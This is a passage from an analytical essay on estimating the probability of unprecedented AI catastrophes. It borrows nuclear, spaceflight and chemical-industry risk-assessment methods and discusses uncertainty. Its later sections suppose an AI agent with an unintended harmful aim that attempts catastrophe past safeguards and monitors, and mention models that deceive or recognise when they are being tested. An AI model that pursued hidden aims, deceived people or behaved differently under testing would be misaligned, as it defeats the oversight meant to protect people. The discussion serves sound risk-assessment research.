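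Another problem is that the count of unlisted scenarios that have occurred is always zero because, as Kaplan and Garrick explain, analysts would add any such scenario to the list. Suppose an industry had five accidents in 50 years, each of a kind that nobody had foreseen. Its analysts would add each kind to the list in turn and could still report no events in the residual category, with a mean frequency of 0.5/50 = 0.01 per year. A more informative count would include every event that was missing from the list on the day it happened. With k such events in T years, the Jeffreys mean is (k + 0.5)/T, which gives 5.5/50 = 0.11 per year for this industry. To make this count for AI, somebody would have to keep dated copies of today's lists and check future events against them.

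The formula also works only if φ stays the same for all T years. A reactor changes slowly, but Jackson and colleagues point out that improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm, and that both attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. A year in which a system that could barely write a working program caused no catastrophe is poor evidence about a system that can break into computer networks. An assessor could give old experience less weight. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, four years count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 years, and the mean rises from 0.125 to 0.27 per year. But the choice of one half is a guess about how fast AI is changing.

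Finally, the damage is also unknown, because there are no casualties to count from a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose the residual category has a frequency of 0.001 per year. It would add one expected death a year to the 1,110 in the three-scenario example if its scenarios would typically kill 1,000 people, but 10,000 if they would typically kill 10 million. Kaplan and Garrick's joint distribution for frequency and damage can represent both possibilities, but the assessor has to decide how much probability to give each without any past events as evidence.

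### Starting from the total

Engineers who know how often similar machines fail can approach the residual category from the other direction. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) start with a belief about the probability that a system will fail for any reason, P_T. They compare it with the probability from the causes that analysts have identified, P_K. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from an unknown cause is

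P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

If an analysis finds a 10 percent chance of failure, and experience with similar systems suggests 30 percent, then P_U is 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percent. Everett and Dezfuli use probability distributions that average 10 and 30 percent, rather than single numbers, and get 23 percent. They also use the analysis to update the estimate of total risk, based on the share of the true risk that the assessor expects such an analysis to find. In their example, that share averages 30 percent.

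Evidence from spaceflight gives some support to such a low figure. Everett and Dezfuli report that early risk assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that eventually became apparent. Seven astronauts died in *Challenger* in 1986, when hot gas leaked past a booster seal and destroyed the external fuel tank. Seven more died in *Columbia* in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam made a hole in the wing. Everett and Dezfuli explain that missing scenarios typically involve organisational problems or unintended interactions between parts. An analyst working from the engineering design is likely to overlook both.

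For rockets, the total can be estimated from past launches. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure rate of launch vehicles has never gone much below 1 in 200 per launch, so nobody should readily believe that a new design will do better than 1 in 500. An AI system that can do most of what a skilled person can has no comparable set of earlier machines. Everett and Dezfuli also argue that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. That seems too strong, because a person can have good reasons for suspecting that a list is incomplete, such as how little anyone understands of a model's workings, without being able to express the suspicion as a number.

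### Estimating the unseen from the seen

Biologists face a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species they have not yet found. A well-known method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Given n observations sorted into kinds, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is approximately

n₁/n

where n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why, imagine removing one observation from the collection and then putting it back as though it had just arrived. It would be a surprise only if nothing else of its kind was there. If 30 out of 200 butterflies are the only ones of their species in the collection, then 30 of the 200 would be surprises, and there is about a 15 percent chance that the next butterfly will be too.

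Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, but these don't meet the method's assumptions. If 30 of 200 incidents in a database were one of a kind, the method would give a 15 percent chance that the next incident was of a kind not yet on the list. That estimate depends on drawing each incident independently from the same population, in which the proportions of the different kinds do not change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many databases rely on voluntary reports, which may cover whatever attracts the most public attention, and that past incidents cannot represent kinds that have not occurred yet. The estimate could be too high or too low, because journalists who look for novelty would make one-off incidents too common in the database, and those who follow up a familiar story would make them too rare.

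The estimate here also depends on how incidents are categorized. If an analyst describes every incident in enough detail, each one becomes unique and the estimate rises to 100 percent. The estimate also covers only the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind, not how severe it will be. Severity matters more here than in a count of butterfly species, because a scenario missing from the list could be catastrophic.

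Applying the method to published lists of risks, such as the 1,725 entries in the MIT repository, could make them look more complete than they are, because the people who write such lists read one another's work. If 60 of the entries described a danger that appeared nowhere else, the estimate would be about 3.5 percent, and the repository might seem almost complete. But every time an author copies a danger that had appeared only once, the estimate falls without anyone having discovered anything. At best, it would give the chance that the next published risk will be new, which is a fact about the literature. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a classification of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness without empirical data to support it.

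### When the argument itself is wrong

A residual category makes room for scenarios that are missing from the list. There may also be mistakes in the analysis of those that are on it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that someone should actually believe is

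P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the report's argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent. The chance that the argument is right and a catastrophe still happens is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million. The chance that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe happens is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are each only one in a thousand, but they raise a stated probability of one in a billion to just over one in a million.

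There is some evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One analysis of the medical literature estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dosing error. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

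Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. An omitted scenario would be an error in the model, so checking the calculation, however carefully, would not remove it.

According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, an early attempt to calculate the likelihood of a reactor accident produced figures between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Regulatory staff judged them useless, partly because they seemed too low to be true. Even the highest figure amounts to one accident in 100 million years of operation. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of an accident per reactor-year if it is, the highest figure rises a hundredfold, to about one in a million. The lowest figure rises to about the same level, because nearly all the risk then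 comes from the possible flaw.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is generally true. But if an argument gives a probability close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, just as almost any alternative to 99.9999 percent is lower. Another objection is that the problem is hopeless because every argument could be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong. For AI, the second argument would need different premises, because two scenario lists that draw on the same literature could easily have the same gap.

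The risk if the argument is wrong is harder to estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, a reader who chose 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent for this risk would get a total of two in a million rather than one in 10,000. The formula shows that nobody should take the report's figure at face value, but the replacement depends on a judgement that may be little better supported than the original figure.

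The correction also matters much less when the stated risk is high. In the example, the second term adds one in 10,000 regardless of the stated risk. That would double the frequency of scenario C in the first worked example, which was 0.0001 per year, but it would make no practical difference to someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. The argument from model error therefore matters mainly for claims that an AI system is extremely safe.

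### What reviewers found in older industries

In July 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the Lewis panel, seven people with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, to examine the *Reactor Safety Study*. In the completeness chapter of *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered it impossible in principle to list every accident sequence. They thought a more useful test was whether analysts could show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted", and they counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk.

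The panel could not agree whether the study passed. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new sequence important enough to double or triple the estimate. American reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown. Some members reasoned that large unlisted risks would probably have started to show up as smaller accidents of the same kinds, and they knew of only one possible case, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Others had what the report calls "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. In a footnote, the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear power plant.

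The Jeffreys calculation supports von Hippel to some extent. If "several hundred" means 500, the operating record alone gives a mean meltdown frequency of 0.5/500, or one in 1,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate was one in 20,000. The record alone could not rule out missing sequences that made meltdowns twenty times as common as the study had calculated, so the members who did rule them out were relying on the absence of smaller accidents and on their trust in the analysts.

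Lewis and colleagues also found gaps in how the study analyzed events it had considered. They were not convinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. In one of the two, an automatic pump shutdown had cut the calculated probability of one type of meltdown by a factor of ten, but many of the other reactors had no such shutdown. Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The panel could not say whether the final estimate was too high or too low.

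In March 1979, six months after the panel reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the *Reactor Safety Study* identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect this. The causes of the accident were already on the list. An organisation that looks only for missing scenarios may neglect the risks it already knows about.

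A later European project, ASSURANCE, tested how far a list depends on who writes it. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams separately assessed the same ammonia store between 1998 and 2001. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. All the teams were given the same documents and basic assumptions, and could question the staff. Some started from a possible accident and worked back to its causes, while others went through the equipment and asked what would happen if each part deviated from normal.

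The teams differed widely in their estimates of both the frequencies and the consequences of accidents, but those that ranked scenarios by probability agreed well on which were the most important. Teams that used a deterministic approach, which puts more weight on what an accident could do than on how likely it is, could produce a completely different ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The margins did not account for the possibility that a team had approached the problem in the wrong way.

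The results are mildly encouraging about ranking AI scenarios by importance, but discouraging about estimating how likely they are. The agreement on rankings is not evidence that the lists were complete, because the teams had the same documents and could have overlooked the same things. An ammonia store also has a fence and a limited number of tanks, whereas teams assessing an AI system would first have to agree on where the system ends.

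The overlap between two teams' lists can be used to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed, a method ecologists call capture-recapture. If one team finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, then the second team has found 60 percent of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 60 percent of all scenarios, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. The two teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. This works only if the teams search independently and every scenario is equally easy to find. Two teams of AI researchers who had read the same papers would have a large overlap, so the method would estimate that few scenarios were missing, even though both teams might have missed the one that eventually happens.

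The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) treats completeness as one of three types of epistemic uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), alongside uncertainty about the model and about its input numbers. A draft from the NRC divides incompleteness into phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that people know about but have no agreed method of assessing.

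The NRC refers to bounding analysis for contributors to risk that an assessment leaves out. The analyst works out the most an omitted accident could plausibly add to the total risk, instead of estimating how likely the accident is. If that amount is negligible, the omission doesn't matter. An AI developer could do something similar for a model that runs on an isolated computer. The developer would assume that every attempt to misuse the model over a network would succeed if the computer were connected, and then estimate only the chance that someone connects it.

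An analyst can only bound an omission they know about, so bounding cannot work for phenomena that nobody has recognised. The guidance also mentions a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, according to the abstract in EverySpec's *NUREG 1855* (2009). Operators watch for events that the assessment did not predict and change the plant or the assessment when they find one. This is reasonable if the first surprises are small, but it would be much less useful against an AI catastrophe that came without warning or left nobody able to correct anything.

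### Lower bounds

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop concentrated on the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. The discussion suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk, because modellers have to choose a few scenarios from a vast number and the total leaves out the rest. Nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of what attackers do, the coverage is partial. Leaving a scenario off the list can also make it more likely, because attackers may look for gaps in the defences.

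The sum over an incomplete list is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. Suppose the true frequencies are 0.001 for a listed scenario and 0.001 for an unlisted one, for a total of 0.002. An assessor who estimates the first at 0.005 and leaves out the second gets a total that is too high, even though the list is incomplete. The Lewis panel found errors in both directions in the *Reactor Safety Study*, and AI assessors have less data to prevent either kind. To claim a true lower bound, they would have to deliberately choose low values for the listed scenarios.

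A lower bound can show that a risk is too large but not that it is small enough. Suppose a government will tolerate a frequency of no more than 0.001 per year. If the listed scenarios alone add up to 0.002, and the estimates are sound, the system fails whatever the list omits. If they add up to 0.0002, the system may pass or fail depending on the missing scenarios. This is why Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds poorly suited to setting limits or giving assurances of safety, which require an upper bound or a worst case.

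They think lower bounds are more useful for finding the main routes to harm, identifying the most important uncertainties, and comparing measures to reduce the risk. Two models that give very different figures for yearly damage may still rank two measures the same way. Similarly, the probabilistic teams in the ASSURANCE project agreed on the order of the scenarios but not on their frequencies.

Comparing measures by how much of the listed risk they remove can still mislead if they have different effects on the missing scenarios. Suppose a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses would remove 40 percent of the listed risk, and a reliable way to shut down an AI system would remove 20 percent. The filter does nothing about dangers other than viruses, while the shutdown might stop a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. If the unlisted risk is as large as the listed risk, and the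 shutdown would remove 30 percent of the unlisted risk, then the shutdown removes 25 percent of the total and the filter removes 20 percent.

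## Can chance be separated from ignorance for an event that has never happened?

Even when a list of scenarios is incomplete, an assessor needs a frequency for each scenario on it and has to separate ignorance of that frequency from chance. The mathematics is simple, but it is harder to say what the frequency means when the event has never happened and could happen only once.

### Two layers of probability

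Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition has two layers. The inner layer is a model of chance, which gives the probability of each outcome for a given frequency φ. The outer layer is the frequency distribution, written here as π(φ). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on reactor risk assessment, combines them in the case of a coin that may be biased. If heads come up with frequency φ, the probability of n heads in m tosses is

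P(n | φ) = C(m, n) φⁿ (1 − φ)^(m−n)

where C(m, n) is the number of different orders in which n heads can fall among m tosses. An analyst who does not know φ averages this result over the distribution:

P(n) = ∫ P(n | φ) π(φ) dφ, for φ from 0 to 1

Someone betting on those m tosses needs only the average, but the average does not show how much of the uncertainty came from each layer.

Two invented worlds show why that can matter. In World A, everyone knows that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent every year. In World B, the yearly chance is either 0 or 20 percent, depending on a fact that nobody has discovered, and the assessors think the two equally likely. The chance for the first year is 10 percent in both worlds. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

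World A: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

World B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.45

World B has a lower figure because there is a 50 percent chance that no catastrophe can ever happen there. An assessor who reported only "10 percent a year" for World B would lead readers to overestimate the ten-year risk by nearly half.

A quiet year also affects the estimates for the two worlds differently. In World B, a quiet year is certain if the frequency is 0 and has a probability of 0.8 if the frequency is 20 percent. By Bayes' theorem, one quiet year lowers the probability of the higher frequency from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The estimated chance of a catastrophe in the following year therefore falls from 10 percent to about 8.9 percent.

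| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance within ten years | 65% | 45% |
| Chance next year, after one quiet year | 10% | 8.9% |
| Chance next year, after ten quiet years | 10% | 1.9% |
| Chance next year, after a catastrophe that people survive | 10% | 20% |

A real assessment may have dozens of unknown quantities, too many to average over by hand, so analysts use nested simulation. An outer loop draws a value for each unknown quantity. An inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates the chance events many times. The computer then repeats both steps with new values. *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015) describes nested simulation as the typical approach to estimating how likely reactor piping is to fail.

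For World B, the outer loop picks a frequency of 0 or 20 percent at random, and the inner loop might simulate 1,000 decades at that frequency. About half of the outer draws produce no catastrophes. In the others, about 893 of the 1,000 decades contain at least one. For World A, every outer draw gives about 651 such decades. If the analysts pool all of World B's decades, they get the 45 percent again, which doesn't show that the frequency is either 0 or 20 percent.

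Readers can also misunderstand the separated results, as the University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns about confidence bounds. A report on World B might give the ten-year risk as "45 percent, with a range of 0 to 89 percent". Of those three figures, only 45 percent cannot be the true frequency, yet the wording makes it look like a best guess with a margin of error.

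Analysts can also measure how much each layer contributes. Let Y be 1 if a catastrophe happens in the period and 0 if not. The law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | φ)] + Var(E[Y | φ])

The first term is the variance that chance would leave, on average, if the analysts learned φ. The second is the variance from not knowing φ. For the first year, World A has 0.09 + 0 and World B has 0.08 + 0.01, so both total 0.09. Over ten years, World B has 0.048 + 0.199, and ignorance accounts for 81 percent of the variance, up from 11 percent in the first year. Its share rises because the luck of individual years matters less over a decade, while the same unknown frequency applies in all ten years.

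### Waiting, monitoring and buying information

A government in World A learns nothing about the risk by waiting. In World B it learns a little, but it has to accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year to lower its estimate by about one percentage point.

Research can be a much better way to learn. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard that completely prevents it costs $8 billion a year. The average loss without the safeguard is $10 billion a year, so a government that goes by averages would buy it in both worlds. In World B, a test that revealed the true frequency would have a 50 percent chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary, so it would save $4 billion on average in the first year alone. In World A, the test would be worth nothing because the frequency is already known.

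Monitoring can give people time to respond in both worlds. In World A, an alarm does not change the estimate for next year, but in World B, near misses would also be evidence that the higher frequency is the true one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes a similar distinction for missile warnings. Officials may know how often a detector gives false alarms without knowing whether it will give one today, and the main remedy is a more reliable detector or an independent one. If they are unsure of an enemy's intentions, they can gather intelligence before they decide. Better information can also make assessors less certain. If those in World B had started out 95 percent sure that the frequency was 0, a worrying discovery might justifiably move them to 50 percent.

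The possibility of learning more later can affect what people should do now. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, which deals with earthquakes, considers the owner of a building whose estimated hazard may later rise above a legal limit. Strengthening a finished building is expensive, and the owner gains little if the estimate falls. A decision should therefore depend only on today's average estimate if that estimate will stay the same for the life of the project. Otherwise, it should also account for how the estimate might change. By the same reasoning, an AI developer in World B has a reason, which a developer in World A lacks, to keep a model on its own servers. If the estimate rises to 20 percent, the developer can shut that model down, but it could not recall published weights.

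### What is repeated, and what stays fixed?

World B has a true frequency because the example stipulates one. For a real scenario, Kaplan and Garrick rely on a thought experiment of many repetitions. The repetitions are easy to imagine in their example of a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly, because the same plant could run for millions of years and the turbine could shut down repeatedly. Human extinction could happen only once, so anyone applying the thought experiment to it has to imagine repeating whole histories and decide what those histories have in common.

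Suppose the undiscovered fact in World B is whether a certain method of training AI produces safe systems.

| What stays fixed in every history | What varies | Ten-year frequency of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, down to the last atom | Nothing, apart from any basic randomness in physics | 0 or 100% |
| The training method and whether it works | Users' requests, staff mistakes, attacks | 0 or 89% |
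| Only that people build advanced AI | All of these, and whether the method works | 45% |

In the top row, almost all the uncertainty is ignorance, since the outcome is already settled but unknown. In the bottom row, it is all chance if the method works in half of the imagined histories. Kaplan and Garrick's definition does not specify which row to use, so two assessors could agree about every fact and still report different amounts of ignorance because they imagined different repetitions.

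They would still agree on the overall probability, which is 45 percent in every row as long as the method either works or fails for the whole of a given history. An analyst who moved this question into the inner loop and drew a new answer for every year would get 65 percent, the figure for World A, by mistakenly treating a lasting fact as if it changed from year to year. For a one-off event, identifying the facts that persist is more important than labeling each uncertainty correctly.

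Exchangeability can also justify a frequency, without imagining other histories. Outcomes are exchangeable if their order doesn't affect how probable someone thinks they are. In World B, a quiet year followed by a catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, and so does a catastrophe followed by a quiet year. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who considers an endless sequence exchangeable must assign probabilities as if there were an unknown frequency with a probability distribution over its possible values. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) introduces frequencies on this basis. This approach works for turbine shutdowns, but extinction would end the sequence, and AI is changing too fast for next year to be interchangeable with last year.

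An assessor can also do without the frequency. Kaplan and Garrick's scale of belief applies to one-time events, and Paté-Cornell recommends estimating the probability of an event that has never occurred from the steps that lead to it. The assessor could still distinguish World B from World A by giving a 50 percent probability to the statement "this training method produces safe systems". That statement is about the actual world, so readers can understand it without imagining history repeating.

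### Is there only one kind of uncertainty?

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the idea that chance and ignorance are different kinds of uncertainty. Flage and colleagues quote his 1990 statement that "probability is always a measure of degree of belief" and that distinctions between probabilities are only a convenience. A tossed coin supports this view. People call the uncertainty chance before the toss and ignorance once the coin has landed and is hidden under somebody's hand, but the National Academies panel on earthquakes points out that a rational person would accept the same bets in both cases.

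The best reply is that a person can learn the result of the covered toss by lifting the hand, but cannot look at a toss that has not happened. Worlds A and B call for the same bet on the first year but different spending on research, and an analyst who kept only the 10 percent could not explain why the spending should differ. Apostolakis thought the distinction useful and could accept all of this, so the disagreement is more about what probability is than about how to assess a risk.

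Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, also answers critics who say that nobody can realistically calculate such probabilities, or that very uncertain results are useless. He replies that analysts use these methods for systems that fail too rarely for them to rely on counting failures, and that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody writes it down. He cites an early assessment of the Space Shuttle that put the loss rate between one in 230 flights and one in 76, with 90 percent confidence. By 2003 there had been two losses in 113 flights, or one in 57. This rate is outside the range but does not refute the assessment, because at a true frequency of one in 76 there would be about a 44 percent chance of two or more losses in 113 flights. For AI catastrophe, even this weak a check would be available only after a catastrophe had happened.

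*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) treats the split between chance and ignorance as a practical choice by the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not. For example, according to the National Academies panel, an analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random or can model individual faults whose positions and stresses are mostly unknown. The average hazard is about the same, but the second model has far more epistemic uncertainty, even though the analyst is no more ignorant than before.

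If the split is a choice, though, decisions should not depend on it, and some do. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) ran a nested simulation of the pressure at which a cracked reactor weld would burst, then moved some of the inputs from one loop to the other. They concluded that, as long as analysts keep the distinction, moving the inputs is likely to change what a decision-maker learns from the results. The same could happen with AI. A regulator might require 95 percent confidence that the ten-year frequency of catastrophe is below 50 percent. If analysts put the training method in the outer loop, World B fails, because there is an even chance that the frequency is 89 percent. If they put it in the inner loop, the frequency is 45 percent and World B passes, although the danger is the same.

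A regulator could avoid this by setting the limit on the overall probability, which is 45 percent either way, or by specifying what belongs in each loop. Machine learning researchers use the same two terms for the uncertainty in a model's predictions and have had similar problems. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the distinction and argues that the choice of measure should depend on the decision to be made.

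### How much detail is worth having?

Not every decision needs two layers of probability. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treating uncertainty. Level 0 only establishes that a hazard exists. Level 1 uses the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound, and level 3 a best estimate. Level 4 gives a single risk curve that combines chance and ignorance, and level 5 gives a family of curves that keeps them separate.

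The lower levels take less work, but they can work badly for an AI catastrophe. Level 1 cannot help a government choose a policy if the worst case is extinction under every policy. A best estimate can hide the danger completely. If assessors in World B thought a frequency of 0 was slightly more likely than 20 percent and reported only the more likely value, they would report no risk.

Level 5 isn't always best, because it takes more work and a family of curves based on guesses can look more scientific than it is. The single curve of level 4 may be enough for a choice that is made before any new evidence could arrive and that nobody will revisit. The extra detail is most useful to people who can still fund research, delay a release or change course, as AI developers and governments often can.

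### Aven's case against defining risk by probability

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, thinks even a family of curves leaves out an essential part of risk. *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) defines risk by events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both. For Aven, probability is only a tool for describing that uncertainty, and the description should also include the background knowledge behind the numbers.

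Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gave an offshore diver a 1 percent probability of health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There was no strong sign of danger at the time, but many divers later had severe health problems. A reader could not tell from the 1 percent figure how little anyone understood about the effects of diving.

He also assesses a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger without using frequencies. In his illustration, the analysts give a probability of 0.005 to a gas release, 0.7 to the gas not igniting at once, 0.2 to it igniting later, and 0.6 to an explosion if it does. The product, 0.00042, is their degree of belief in an explosion that would kill ten people. They leave out frequencies because these would be hard to interpret and would complicate the analysis for no clear benefit. But the result depends on assumptions, such as how many people are nearby.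 For the real plant, the estimated frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths was 56 times higher in an updated study with the full engineering details than in the first assessment.

A defender of probability would reply that analysts can include doubts about their assumptions in the calculation. If the analyst of the 1970s had given a 10 percent probability to some unknown effect that would harm half of all divers, the answer would have been about 6 percent instead of 1 percent. According to Flage and colleagues, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan hold that probability itself is "perfect" and that any fault lies in how people measure it. Flage and colleagues think this can be true when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision. Usually, though, experts hand their results to a minister or a manager who doesn't share their knowledge. To that person, a 10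 percent based on plentiful data looks the same as one based on a string of guesses.

Aven is persuasive about what a report should contain, but less so about how to define risk. His own description of risk still includes probabilities, and a government with a limited budget needs them to compare an AI safeguard with a flood barrier. The government also needs to know which assumptions would change the figures most, and a frequency distribution does not show an assumption that every analyst shares.

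*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes up Aven's criticism and argues that the uncertainty in existential risks from AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn describes a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star, and three hidden faces. One in three is a reasonable probability for a star, but half of the die is still unknown. He would add separate measures of belief and plausibility to show that ignorance.

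### An AI system that may have a harmful aim

An AI catastrophe might happen only once, but many of the events that lead up to it could happen repeatedly. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for a million tasks a year. The agent may have an aim that its developers did not intend, and achieving that aim would lead to a catastrophe. Three inputs determine the risk.

| Input | Ignorance | Chance |
|---|---|---|
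| Does the system have a harmful aim? | Whether this model has one | Before training, whether the next model will have one |
| How often does it act on the aim? | The average rate of attempts | When the attempts occur |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Whether they have a flaw that lets every attempt through | Isolated lapses, such as an alarm that a tired operator misses |

Uncertainty about whether an AI model has a harmful aim is partly due to chance before training, but afterward it is due to ignorance. If researchers trained 100 models in the same way and found harmful aims in 10 of them, they would have a fair idea of the rate, and the result of the next training run would be mostly chance. Once that run is over, the model either has the aim or it doesn't. The researchers would still put the probability at about 10 percent, but they could now reduce their uncertainty by examining the model.

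Evidence about the rate of attempts has the opposite effect. Nobody knows the rate at first, but tests can narrow it down until most of the remaining uncertainty is about which tasks will set off an attempt. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* describes a similar case in engineering, where more wind records improve the model of the load on a building but the wind itself remains random. Lohn gives the example of evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time. Such evidence turns some ignorance into known randomness, but experts would still not know when a model would start to deceive people outside the test, or how society would respond.

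Safeguards can belong in either column, and the choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose the model has a 10 percent probability of having the aim and, if it has it, makes one attempt a year on average. The safeguards have a 10 percent chance of failing. If this means that each attempt has its own independent chance of getting through, the probability of catastrophe is

one year: 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.95 percent

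ten years: 0.1 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 6.3 percent

But the 10 percent might be the probability of a permanent flaw that lets every attempt through, with no danger if the flaw is absent. In that case the figures are

one year: 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.63 percent

ten years: 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − e^(−10)) = 1.0 percent

The ten-year risks differ by a factor of six. The company could find out which description is more accurate by hiring people to attack the safeguards. If a few attacks succeed for unrelated reasons, the failures are mostly chance, and a second, independent safeguard would stop many of them. If every successful attack uses the same flaw, the company can repair that flaw.

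Attempts are also much better evidence of a model's aim than catastrophes are. Suppose the failures are independent and a year passes without a catastrophe. The probability that the model has the aim falls only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, because the safeguards would probably have stopped any attempt. If the company has monitors that would detect every attempt and they detect none that year, the probability falls to 3.9 percent instead. That figure applies only to the current model. A replacement may have a different aim, and a year without attempts by the old model is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two share the same causes of harmful aims.

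## Where do the numbers for unprecedented AI catastrophes come from?

A company assessing such an agent in practice would need evidence for every figure in the calculation: how likely the harmful aim is, how often the agent would act on it, and how well the safeguards work. It could draw on records of past incidents, tests of AI systems, and expert judgement. For a catastrophe that has never happened, records and tests cover only some of the steps from cause to harm, and experts have to estimate the rest.

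### Incidents, tests and judgement

Assessors can use incident records to check whether a risk model would have predicted past harm. Jackson and colleagues describe several obstacles. Sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did, and few record which tools the attackers used, so it is hard to know how much of the harm to attribute to AI. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will also be fewer attacks without AI for comparison. Researchers may then have to measure AI's contribution with experiments that give an AI model to some volunteers and not others.

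Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm. But an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, and a developer may train it specifically to do well on that test. Most tests also measure performance on a fixed task under controlled conditions, so they reveal little about how defenders would respond.

Jackson and colleagues see the growing reliance on expert judgement as partly a way to make up for these weaknesses. Few people understand both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and even they struggle to give informed estimates without data from incidents and tests.

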